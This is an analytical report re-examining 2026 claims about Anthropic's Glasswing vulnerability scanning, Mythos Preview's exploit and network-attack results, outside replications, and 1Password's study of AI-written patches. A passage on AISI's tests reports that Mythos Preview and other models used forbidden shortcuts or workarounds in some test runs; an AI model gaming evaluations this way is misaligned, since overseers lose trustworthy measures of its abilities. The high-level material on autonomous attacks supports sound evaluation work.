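Below the totals, Anthropic publishes a ledger with one entry for each finding that it has reported or plans to report. Most entries show little more than a status, severity ratings and a hash. The hash is a code that will let outsiders check the details once Anthropic publishes them. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has compared the ledger with the dashboard several times.

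In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 2,736 entries in Anthropic's ledger in September. Anthropic had marked 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, but the dashboard showed 421 patched findings, more than twice as many as the ledger. Garrity suspected that Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger and had not reviewed it properly.

A delay in publication probably explains part of the gap. Anthropic's policy was to wait 45 days after a patch before sharing full technical details, and a project's name appears in the ledger only when the disclosure window closes. Garrity could see which 113 projects the 202 fixed findings belonged to, so Anthropic may mark a finding as fixed only when it reveals the finding.

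But the delay can't explain everything. By mid-October all 421 of the August patches were more than 45 days old, yet the November ledger showed only 217 fixed findings. Anthropic may be slow to publish. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity reports had passed the company's 90-day deadline without publication, and gave their maintainers another 30 days. Meanwhile the dashboard's count of patches had grown to 629. The share accounted for in the ledger fell from almost half in August to about a third in November, and readers mostly have to take Anthropic's word for the rest.

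Garrity's other work suggests that the ledger's count is too low rather than the dashboard's too high. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 442 CVEs that Garrity could attribute to Anthropic from public records. Some may come from work outside the open-source scan, so they can't confirm the dashboard's 629, but they make it hard to believe that maintainers had fixed only the ledger's 217 flaws. VulnCheck's summary still highlights the 217 and contrasts it with 37,966 findings.

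#### Do withdrawals undermine the true positive rate?

In September, Garrity noted that Anthropic had withdrawn more findings than it had marked as fixed, and said this made him question the true positive rate, then 91.4%. VulnCheck raised the question again in November, when Anthropic had withdrawn 419 findings and the rate was 94.2%.

Anthropic withdraws an entry if the finding was false, but also if the bug was already known or if someone edits the details, which gives the finding a new hash and a new entry. Many withdrawn findings may also have been direct reports, which the true positive rate never included.

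If all 419 withdrawn findings were false and the firms had confirmed every one, the number of valid findings would fall from 6,009 to 5,590, and the rate from 94.2% to 87.7%. The August rate would fall from 91.4% to 86.5%. Withdrawals could therefore lower the rate by several points at most. Garrity's comparison of withdrawals with fixes is a weak measure of accuracy, because the number of fixes depends on how quickly maintainers work.

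The 94.2% rate does not include the curl batch, because those reports came from OSS Scanner and did not go through the firms. VulnCheck still cites the batch as evidence against the rate, using an early count in which Stenberg had rejected 19 of 34 reports.

#### What the duplicates show

The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two in late August to 1,654 in November (VulnCheck's article also gives 1,670 in one place). VulnCheck took the rise as proof of an earlier warning that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic delayed acting on them.

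That is a misreading, because Anthropic marks a finding as a duplicate when it is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. If the bug was already known from elsewhere, the entry counts as withdrawn. The sudden rise is also partly due to a change in labels. The August ledger listed its two entries as "merged", and EconoTimes considers the categories not directly comparable.

The duplicates created extra work for maintainers, who had to sort them out or answer the same report twice. Anthropic says it found that many of the findings it had already reported were repeats, and removed them from its totals. It doesn't say how many, but we can estimate the number roughly from two other figures. On 8 October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet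 Delivers Few Fixes*). On 2 November the dashboard showed 3,225 direct reports. If these figures describe the same reports, about a third of them dropped out of the count within a month, and most of those were presumably duplicates.

This hardly affects the 94.2%. The totals for direct reports, all reports and acknowledgements fell in November, but the number of findings reported after review did not. The firms seem to have caught most of the repeats themselves.

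Another part of the September analysis gives better evidence for Garrity's warning about delay. In 18 of the findings Anthropic revealed, the maintainers had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

#### Anthropic's response and VulnCheck's interest

Poireault, a reporter for Infosecurity Magazine, asked Anthropic about the November analysis and had received no answer by publication. Anthropic's definitions and its note on the lower totals address some of the criticism, but they don't explain the gap between 217 and 629.

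Poireault's article also shows that the ledger is easy to misread. It describes the 5,276 entries left after subtracting duplicates and withdrawals as validated, unique vulnerabilities. But a firm can't have validated most of them, because direct reports make up 63% of what Anthropic has sent to maintainers.

VulnCheck sells data that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities to repair first. It benefits if customers believe that AI companies produce large numbers of unimportant findings, and its September analysis ends with an advertisement for its products. Cornelißen mentions this interest, but found that VulnCheck had copied the individual numbers correctly. He has an interest as well, since his own organisation runs a smaller AI search for vulnerabilities and contrasts its careful checking with Anthropic's mass reporting. Garrity repeatedly says that AI tools are valuable for finding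 vulnerabilities. His counts are useful because anyone can repeat them, but his interpretations need checking against Anthropic's definitions.

### Does Claude exaggerate severity?

Garrity's strongest criticism is about severity ratings. Among the findings that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The September analysis does not give the number of findings behind these percentages.

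Anthropic instead publishes a comparison with the firms. Claude and the firms chose exactly the same severity for 88.0% of the 1,868 findings compared. This looks much better than both the comparison with maintainers and Anthropic's own result from May.

| Judge | Findings compared | Rated high or critical by Claude | Rated high or critical by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the firms, May | 1,752 | 100% | 62.4% |
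| Maintainers, September | not given | 91.5% | 51.3% |
| The firms, November | 1,868 | 76.6% | 75.5% |

The May figures include only findings that Claude had rated high or critical, and the reviewers agreed with 1,094 of those 1,752, or 62%. In November the firms agreed with 1,373 of the 1,430 findings that Claude had given those ratings, or 96%. Most of this increase over about five months probably comes from the choice of findings.

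The November comparison includes only findings in the ledger, which covers those Anthropic has reported or is about to report. Anthropic reports severe flaws first, so if a firm downgrades a finding to medium, Anthropic is less likely to report it soon, and it may never enter the comparison. By May, reviewers had already judged 493 findings valid but less than high in severity, although Claude had rated them high or critical. The November comparison contains only 57 such cases, which fits this explanation. Changes in Claude's ratings can't account for the absence of the other findings, at least 436 of them, because Anthropic records Claude's rating before any outside review.

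Even this favourable selection shows a weakness in Claude's critical ratings. The firms agreed with only 170 of the 302 (56%), lowering 110 to high and 22 to medium or low.

The comparison with maintainers is also biased, because Anthropic usually takes a maintainer's rating from a published advisory, which leaves out findings that maintainers rejected or never answered. The 51.3% therefore covers only flaws that maintainers took seriously enough to rate. Maintainers agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high and critical ratings, fairly close to the 62% in May. These two results give a better idea of Claude's accuracy than the 88% does.

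Maintainers are not neutral judges of severity. curl, for example, gave a Low rating to a flaw that CISA scored at 9.1. Public records of Anthropic's CVEs show a somewhat higher share of severe flaws. Of 300 CVEs that Garrity had tracked by late September, 39 were critical and 141 high, or 60% together, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). These are flaws that somebody considered worth a CVE, so the share among all of Claude's findings is probably lower.

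Anthropic attributes the gap to project-specific rules that maintainers apply and Claude doesn't have when it rates a finding. Garrity suspects that the model makes a generic judgement because nobody with expertise in severity wrote its instructions. Both explanations suggest that more information about the project would help. The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after many widely used open-source projects and takes part in Glasswing, based each scan on the project's own threat model. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports few false positives and some critical vulnerabilities. But better instructions may not prevent every kind of exaggeration. With curl, Claude rated nearly every finding low, and its main mistake was calling them vulnerabilities at all.

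Claude's severity ratings considerably overstate the danger. Anthropic corrected for this in its May projection by multiplying the 6,202 candidates Claude had rated high or critical by 62.4%, which predicted nearly 3,900 confirmed ones. The projection assumes that unreviewed findings will be confirmed at the same rate as reviewed ones, which nobody has tested.

### The partners' 129,000 vulnerabilities

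In October Anthropic said that Glasswing had uncovered at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. This is the largest Glasswing figure, but it doesn't appear on the dashboard. Anthropic's own open-source scanning had added 5,500 by October. Outsiders can follow only these on the dashboard, about 4% of the total.

The partners know their own code and have to repair it, which gives them a reason to reject false findings. But they also received early access to a restricted model, and some sell security products. A few have published their own figures. According to Anthropic's May update, Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Cloudflare's team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers. But a total that adds up the partners' results may combine different ways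 of counting, since one partner may count each faulty line of code while another counts a group of related errors as one vulnerability.

Anthropic said that more than 33,000 of the 134,500 vulnerabilities had been rated high or critical. It called this a likely undercount, because the data came from a survey of only some partners, and expected the true impact to be "at least five times higher". Five times 33,000 is 165,000, more than all the vulnerabilities in the announcement. The estimate can only be right if the partners found many more flaws than the 129,000 and if those outside the survey resemble those in it, but partners with impressive results have more reason to answer such a survey.

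The critics also tend to overlook the partners' fixes. Poireault's headline is that Glasswing "delivers few fixes", but the ledger leaves out the fixes partners made in their own products. Mozilla alone counts 271 repaired Firefox vulnerabilities, more than the ledger's 217. Nobody outside the project can say how many fixes the partners have made in total.

### Schneier's objection and the report due in July

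Security expert Bruce Schneier objected to the May update in a blog post, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026). He welcomed the discovery of so many vulnerabilities but found it strange that almost none had a patch. He wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" that he did not understand, and criticised Anthropic for withholding details and asking for trust. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. People who have tried to reproduce its results are better placed to judge that claim.

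Anthropic had already given three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers had issued fixes without an advisory, and maintainers had too much to do. Several had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Later dashboards make it possible to test the explanation about time. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports by 22 May. By 26 August, 96 days later, they had patched 421 findings, including any that Anthropic reported after 22 May. So they had fixed at most 26% of the original 1,596 after the full 90 days. By 2 November the maximum was 39%. Any duplicates among the original reports would raise these shares a little, and Anthropic may have missed some patches.

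Schneier was therefore right that the early date didn't fully explain the low number of patches. By late August that number had more than quadrupled, as Anthropic had predicted, but most of the reports remained unpatched. Overloaded maintainers are a plausible cause, given what curl and Node.js have experienced. Another plausible cause is that many reports describe bugs that maintainers don't consider urgent, or don't consider vulnerabilities. The dashboard doesn't distinguish between these causes because it has no category for reports that maintainers have rejected. A count of rejections would do more to settle the argument than another total of candidates, and Anthropic could at least publish the number of rejections among the 3,635 reports that maintainers have answered.

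At the launch Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days, which the blog flyingpenguin calculated as around 6 July. The blog advised companies to postpone any decision that depended on Mythos's abilities until independent experts had reviewed the report. It does not seem to have appeared. Anthropic's *Security* page, which lists its security announcements, shows no Glasswing report between 30 July and 2 December, and Garrity wrote in September that the ledger had not been updated between 22 May and shortly before his analysis.

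The May update came out well within 90 days, so Anthropic could argue that it met the promise. But Anthropic called it "an initial update" in the title and said that much more detail would follow once users had widely installed the patches. The dashboard has since provided some of that detail for open-source software. For the partners' products, the public still has little more than Anthropic's totals and the few figures that individual companies have chosen to release.

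## Can outsiders reproduce what a restricted model found?

Researchers without access to Mythos have used public models to find several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased, but mostly after someone had picked the right file or function. None of them tried to repeat the working attacks that Mythos wrote. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had access and confirmed that Mythos can attack simulated networks. By May, AISI had recorded the same success rate for a public model on the main simulated network.

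Much of the argument about Mythos confuses two questions, whether Anthropic described the model accurately and whether its ability is rare enough to justify restricting access. Running Mythos itself can answer the first, and trying to get the same result from another model can help answer the second.

### What Anthropic claimed in April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network if it runs OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic said it had thousands more vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, but it described only a few because over 99% of its findings were still unpatched.

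Anthropic also claimed that Mythos can write exploits, programs that use a vulnerability to carry out an attack. In a test on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos produced 181 working exploits, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts Mythos needed. The test also left out the sandbox and other defences that would contain such an attack in the real browser.

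The boldest claim was that Mythos could do all this alone. It found a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that gives an attacker full control of a server sharing files over NFS. Anthropic says that no human took part in finding or exploiting this flaw, CVE-2026-4747, after the first request. But with browsers, Mythos built a first attack alone, and researchers then worked with it to make the attack more serious. Anthropic also reports that after several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos had no working remote attack, although it did write attacks that work for someone who already has an account on the machine.

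Anthropic limited access to Mythos to give defenders a head start. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's main worry was the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. A test that measures only how well other models find flaws therefore does not address the main reason for the restriction.

### Showing a model the right function

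AISLE, which has also found many flaws in curl, published its replication within two days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight inexpensive models the function that contains the FreeBSD flaw. He told them that the function handles network data and pointed out which value an attacker could control. Each model got one request and no tools, and all eight found the flaw. The cheapest model cost 11 cents per million tokens, the word fragments by which companies bill AI use.

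The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One of the eight models worked out the whole problem and another worked out part of it, although Fort had given them a hint to "consider wraparound behavior". Wraparound happens when a number grows too large for its storage and starts again from the other end. The flaw depends on it, because an attacker can choose a packet number so far out of range that OpenBSD treats it as both too low and too high.

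Fort's original FreeBSD test did not include the patched code, so a model that calls everything vulnerable would have passed it. A reader, Chase Brower, pointed out that one of the models still reported the flaw in the patched function. Fort then ran seven models on both versions, mostly three times each. The models found the flaw in all 20 runs on the vulnerable code, but they also reported a flaw in 13 of 19 runs on the patched code.

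Fort accepts that his results are an upper bound on what these models could do without help, but argues that a good automated system would narrow the search in the same way and filter out the false alarms. Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* counted Fort's experiment twice, once as his and once as the AI company Hugging Face's, as a reader pointed out in the comments.

The models also discussed how to exploit the FreeBSD flaw. The attack code was too long for the available space, so Mythos had split it over several requests. None of Fort's models proposed this, but several proposed other solutions, which Fort did not test.

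### Three out of three, and none out of eight

*We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* is by Vidoc Security, which sells an AI tool for finding vulnerabilities. Vidoc tested two stronger public models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five cases that Anthropic had made public and the maintainers had patched. Vidoc chose the file to search. The model divided it into pieces, and a separate AI agent searched each piece and could consult the rest of the project. Each model had three attempts per case.

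Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in Botan, an encryption library, every time. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, and GPT-5.4 never did. Neither model fully identified the flaws in FFmpeg, which processes video, or wolfSSL, another encryption library. Only 15 of the 30 attempts found the flaw Anthropic described, so the title of Vidoc's article overstates the result. Vidoc tested no clean code. It used 42 agents per run on the FreeBSD file alone, but does not report how many false alarms they raised.

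Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, got almost the opposite result. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), its researchers gave five public models the whole file containing a FreeBSD or OpenBSD flaw and asked each to find the vulnerability, eight times per flaw. None of the 80 answers fully explained the flaw. When given only the vulnerable function, the three leading commercial models recognised the nature of the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 attempts.

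Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts at Vidoc but in none of the eight at Semgrep. The most likely explanation is that Vidoc's agents examined the file piece by piece, while Semgrep asked one broad question about the whole file.

Semgrep says that its whole-file test follows Anthropic's method, but the two are only partly alike. Anthropic's agents could run the program, add debugging code and check suspected flaws, and Anthropic ran them a thousand times on OpenBSD, compared with Semgrep's eight attempts. A model that finds a flaw in one attempt out of twenty would miss it in all eight about two thirds of the time.

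Fort's second experiment, in *System Over Model*, falls between these two. It uses a simple scanner that has a cheap model write notes on a file, looks for flaws, and then reviews its own findings several times. He tried six models on the complete FreeBSD file, before and after the patch. The table counts attempts in which a model correctly identified the flaw.

| Test | What the models saw | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw | False alarms on patched FreeBSD code | Cost |
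|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | One function, with hints | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 13 of 19 | No total given |
| Vidoc Security | One file, split into pieces | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | Not tested | Under $30 per file |
| Semgrep | One file | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | Not tested | Not given |
| Fort, scanner | One file, with AI-written notes | 13 of 18 | Not reported | 1 of 18 | Under $100, including other scans |

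The scanner's single false alarm is much better than 13 out of 19. But Fort checked only whether the models reported the same flaw again in the patched file, so the figure would leave out any other mistaken findings in that file.

### Rediscovery and discovery

All the results in the table are rediscoveries. The testers knew that the code contained a flaw, where it was and what a correct answer looked like. Someone searching a whole project for unknown flaws knows none of this, and must decide where to look and which of many plausible findings to investigate.

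The FreeBSD kernel directory that Fort scanned has about 35,000 files. Searching them all could cost $1.05 million at Vidoc's upper limit of $30 per file. Anthropic avoided such a cost by having Claude rank the files first, and spent less than $20,000 on its thousand runs on OpenBSD. A scanner that wrongly flagged one in 18 clean files would also produce about 1,900 false alarms in 35,000 files, and checking them at half an hour each would take more than 900 hours.

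A published patch makes rediscovery easier still, because it shows which lines were wrong. A model that trained on the patch, or can look it up, may repeat the answer without working it out. FreeBSD released its patch on 26 March, and the security firm Calif published an exploit made with Opus 4.6 three days later, according to flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*. Opus 4.6 was already available when the patch came out, so it can't have learned of the patch in training. But an agent could find it online or in the project's later history, and Vidoc doesn't say whether it blocked either route. Anthropic had the same problem in its own tests, where Mythos referred to published instructions when asked to exploit some known Linux flaws.

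Flyingpenguin argues that these replications refute any claim that only Mythos can do such work. That is a reasonable conclusion about finding the FreeBSD flaw. Calif's exploit also shows that an older public model can help write a working attack. But Anthropic says people had to guide Opus 4.6, and they were attacking a flaw that FreeBSD had already announced.

#### What AISLE discovered

The replicators' best evidence is that they found new flaws. Fort ran his scanner on the FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. After ten hours, hundreds of findings had passed the automatic review. AISLE examined the 30 to 40 most promising with help from AI coding assistants, and several were real. The maintainer of FreeBSD's NFS code confirmed one bug, and the FreeBSD security team began investigating a memory error about 26 years old.

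Finding flaws across a whole project was cheap here, although the $100 covers only the use of the models, not the people who checked the findings. The result doesn't show whether CVE-2026-4747 would have been among the few dozen findings that AISLE examined. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar reran the scanner on about 50 files with two models that anyone can download, and both at first appeared to miss the flaw.

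Fort made a stronger case in June in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*. After Anthropic's showcased FreeBSD flaw was patched, AISLE found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD, all of which FreeBSD confirmed, so AISLE and Anthropic had three FreeBSD CVEs each. In the April release of OpenSSL, an encryption library used across the internet, AISLE was credited with five CVEs and Anthropic with one of them. Fort concedes that AISLE does not match Mythos at writing exploits, but he argues that defenders mainly need to find and fix flaws, and that widely available models are good enough for this.

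The CVEs show that AISLE can discover serious flaws without Mythos. They are a poor measure of which system finds more, because they include only published findings. Fort considers it extremely unlikely that Mythos had already found AISLE's three FreeBSD flaws, because the advisories would then have credited both companies. But the advisories would have credited Anthropic only if it had reported the flaws, and Fort acknowledges that both companies may have unpublished findings.

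Anthropic did not publish enough for an exact replication. It only paraphrased its main prompt, describing it as essentially a request to find a security vulnerability in the program. It gave the number of runs on OpenBSD, but not how many found nothing or produced a false report. For some of the unpublished flaws, it released hashes but no details. Vidoc points out that outsiders can inspect only the patched examples.

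### The UK institute's simulated networks

AISI ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. AISI has no security product to sell, though it relies on developers for early access to their models. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises, in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

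A harder test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos started with access to the network and could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, though AISI gives no cost in dollars. It took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos could not complete a second test, "Cooling Tower", which simulates a network with industrial equipment.

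These results support Anthropic's claim that Mythos can carry out long attacks without human help. They provide little evidence about its ability to find unknown flaws in well-tested software, because AISI's experts had built the vulnerabilities into the networks. The networks also had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. Because the task was to attack rather than to report flaws, the test included no clean code for measuring false positives.

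Models may also succeed in some such tests by breaking the rules. AISI later found that Mythos Preview used forbidden shortcuts or workarounds in 7.8% of test runs, the lowest share among five models, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

### The 198 severity ratings

In April Anthropic supported its claim of thousands of severe flaws with a review of 198 reports, in which its contractors chose exactly the same severity as Claude 89% of the time. Bruce Schneier and David Lie, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security), object that the review doesn't measure how often Mythos flags sound code as flawed, and they call the published examples a "highlight reel".

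The 89% figure measures agreement about severity, not the rate of false alarms. The 198 reports also weren't a random sample. Anthropic sent its most severe findings to the contractors first, after another copy of Mythos had filtered out reports that seemed wrong or unimportant. The 89% can't show how many false alarms that filter removed, or how many it let through among the milder findings.

Schneier and Lie have weaker grounds for suspecting that Mythos raises many false alarms. They point to tests in which similar models reported flaws in code that had already been patched, as happened in AISLE's. But those models could read only a single function, while Mythos could run the program and check for memory errors with AddressSanitizer, which detects when a program uses memory it shouldn't. All 112 Firefox bugs that Anthropic had earlier reported from Opus 4.6 proved real. AddressSanitizer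 can't detect logic errors, such as a login check that an attacker can bypass, and Anthropic admits that it has no equally reliable way to confirm those. An overall false alarm rate would be most useful for these errors.

Later reviews answered part of the objection. Help Net Security notes in *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* that by 22 May outside firms had judged 91% of 1,900 findings valid, but nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119. Reviewers agreed with only 62% of the high and critical severity ratings.

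### A test that would settle the argument

A decisive test would hide the answers from everyone who runs or grades it. An organiser with access to all the models, such as AISI, could collect flaws that maintainers have confirmed but not yet published. The flaws would have to come from several sources, because a set found only by Mythos would favour it. Fort's test on the 26-year-old FreeBSD flaw is biased the other way, towards the six models he tested. They found the flaw in 17 of 19 attempts, but AISLE knew about it only because one of them had already found it.

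Each model would search whole projects, with the same tools and no internet access. Some copies of the code would contain the flaws and others would have them repaired. Nobody can prove that a large program has no other flaws, so graders would need to investigate unexpected findings before counting them as false alarms. They would judge each report without knowing which model wrote it or which copy the model had searched.

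The models should also have equal dollar budgets, including the cost of the people who check the output. A cheap model could then make many attempts for the price of one by an expensive model, which is AISLE's main argument for using cheap models. A separate round should test exploit writing, counting an attack as successful only if it takes over a fully protected machine.

The test would have to be much larger than those published so far. Vidoc used five cases and Semgrep two. If one model finds 60% of the flaws and another finds 30%, the test would need about 40 flaws for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

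### What public models have shown since

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is generally available, solved "The Last Ones", one of AISI's test networks, in three of ten attempts, as many as Mythos Preview did in April. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes from AISI's evaluation that the models are equally good at finding vulnerabilities. The evaluation doesn't fully support that conclusion, because AISI's networks mainly test how well a model attacks.

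By May AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It solved "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The difference between six and three successes could easily be chance, since two equally capable models with nine successes in 20 attempts between them would differ by at least that much more than a third of the time. But no other model had yet completed "Cooling Tower".

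The gap was wider for exploits. On ExploitBench, a test of attacks on the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, Mythos achieved the most serious result on 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, while GPT-5.5 did so on one or two. This fits the view in Semgrep's *Mythos* that the model's biggest advance was in writing exploits. The replications that did most to make Mythos seem ordinary had not tested exploit writing.

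Models that anyone can download have been catching up too. In July AISI found that they were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills, down from six to ten months in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. With that lag, they would have reached Mythos Preview's April level between August and November, but AISI warned against such projections because its comparison covered progress only up to February, before the jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

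## Do studies of AI security skills and defences survive re-analysis?

Critics found errors in several studies published in 2026, but the main results mostly survived in a narrower form. The longest dispute is about 1Password's finding that AI models rarely repair complex vulnerabilities properly. The true rate may be higher or lower than the 26% 1Password published, but no critic has shown that the models did well. Published defences against attacks on AI models have fared much worse. Researchers retested twelve of them with stronger attacks and broke most.

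### 6,080 patches for six vulnerabilities

In August 2026, 1Password, which sells a password manager, launched a research unit called Off-by-1 Labs with a study of AI-written patches. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that 26.0% of 6,080 patches closed the vulnerability without causing other problems. Another 20.1% closed it but changed the program's behaviour in other ways, for example by rejecting valid input. The remaining 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or did both.

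Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet chose the six vulnerabilities in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, including one in the Linux kernel and one in the Chrome browser. All six became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026, and the maintainers' fix for each one changed several files, functions or code paths. The dates matter because a model may have been trained on the fix for an older flaw. Hoodlet told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that this artificially raises the success rates in many earlier studies.

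OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches per vulnerability, 20 for each combination of nine prompts and three ways of working. 1Password excluded 400 of the 6,480 total patches because the model seemed to have looked up the real fix.

The 26% is a poor estimate of how often AI repairs an ordinary flaw. Six vulnerabilities are a small sample, even with many patches for each, and the results varied considerably between them. 1Password also chose them for their difficulty, and Wheeler notes that news reports often left this out. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* tested AI agents on 63 vulnerabilities chosen for variety. The best agents of early 2026 repaired about 45 of them correctly (71%), up from 33 (52%) for an agent from 2025.

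### Why 26% and 86% can both be right

In September Trail of Bits replied that 1Password's benchmark "misrepresents AI patching". According to Wheeler, Trail of Bits used the patches 1Password had released and counted 2,634 of 3,067 (86%) as blocking the exploit supplied with the task. It also objected that some prompts told the models to apply a wrong fix or forbade them to test their work, and that the models ran only at their default reasoning settings.

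The 86% measures how often a patch stopped one known attack. The 26% counts only patches that closed every known route to the vulnerability and left the rest of the program unchanged. A patch that blocks the route shown in the exploit but misses a second route to the same flaw therefore counts towards the 86% but not the 26%. Reviewers repeatedly found this mistake in the patches.

Several other measures fall between these two. In *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証*, an article for the Japanese outlet ITmedia, 山下 (2026) reports that 51.5% of the patches left the original vulnerability open. The other 48.5% must have closed it, although some of those added a new one.

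| What counts as success | Patches counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clean fix that also removes the underlying cause | 6,080 | 17% |
| Clean fix | 6,080 | 26.0% |
| Fix, even if it changes other behaviour | 6,080 | 46.1% |
| Original flaw closed, even if the patch adds another | 6,080 | 48.5% |
| Supplied exploit blocked | 3,067 | 86% |

The fairest comparison with the 86% is thus 48.5%, not 26%. Incomplete repairs probably explain part of the remaining gap, and the choice of patches may explain another part, since Trail of Bits counted only about half as many. Wheeler writes that Trail of Bits considers the 86% far too generous as a measure of repair.

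The 17% in the first row comes from 1Password's research page. It is lower than 26% because many of the clean fixes were fragile. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, the vulnerable code runs text from users as if it were part of the program. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the text, which stopped the demonstration attack, but an attacker may find other characters that work. A sound repair would replace the component that runs the text with a restricted one.

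Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* that benchmark scores often don't distinguish blocking an attack from repairing the flaw. PatchBench does check for this difference, and 67 of its 213 tasks (31%) were not solved by any agent.

### How much the prompts explain

By 1Password's own figures, 31% of the models' patches were clean fixes when the prompt contained only accurate information, compared with 15% when it was wrong about the cause or the repair. Prompts that proposed a plausible but wrong fix seem to have done the most harm. According to 山下, 7.4% of the patches they produced were clean fixes, compared with 24.7% for prompts that proposed no fix.

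The objection about wrong instructions is therefore correct, but the instructions account for only about five percentage points (26% versus 31%). Nobody has measured the effect of higher reasoning settings, which would require new runs. Permission to run tests could matter more than either, since a model that can't test its patch can't check whether the attack still works.

1Password says it wanted to model the constraints developers plausibly face, including incorrect information. Security reports do often misdiagnose a flaw, and an agent that notices the mistake is more useful than one that obeys. In some runs the models followed the prompt even though their own tools had returned information that contradicted it, which is a real weakness. But 1Password decided how many of the nine prompts would mislead the models, and a different mix would have produced a different average. The study has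 no evidence about how often real developers give wrong instructions, which it would need to justify such an average.

### Errors in the grading

The two models under test each graded their own patches and the other's, and 1Password averaged the results. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a polemical analysis by the blog flyingpenguin, takes most of its evidence from 1Password's own paper. The blog had earlier attacked Anthropic's claims about Mythos. The automated grade matched 1Password's own review only 65.9% of the time. The graders had five outcomes to choose from, so they didn't necessarily misjudge whether a third of the patches fixed the flaw. A disagreement about whether a fix changed other behaviour would presumably count as a mismatch too.

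1Password gave the graders a faulty reference answer for Copy Fail, the Linux flaw. It told them to treat the kernel maintainers' first repair as the right answer, but that repair restored earlier code containing an off-by-one error, in which a program counts one too many or one too few. The maintainers corrected this in their next change. Because the reference answer contained the error, a patch with the same error looked correct. Of the 783 patches for Copy Fail, 248 contained the error, and the graders caught it in 24.

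flyingpenguin concludes that 1Password's published figures are false. The errors do matter, but they made the models look better than they were. If each of the 224 missed patches counts as adding a vulnerability, the share of patches that did so rises from 4.5% to about 8%. If the graders had called all 224 of them clean fixes, the correct share of clean fixes would be about 22%. The graders also passed many Chrome patches that moved the vulnerability to another part of the code instead of removing it. So while Trail of Bits argues that the study underrates AI models, the grading errors suggest that it overrates them.

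The accusation of disinformation is harder to defend, since the authors documented these errors in their paper. But they left them out of the announcement that most people read, and the revised announcement still doesn't mention the 65.9%.

People with no stake in the result could settle much of this by grading a random sample of patches without knowing which model or prompt produced each one. About 300 patches would be enough to estimate the share of clean fixes to within five percentage points. But the graders would need to know the six programs well. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that judging a patch often takes at least as much understanding as writing a correct one, which may be why nobody has done this grading.

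### 1Password's revision and the interests on both sides

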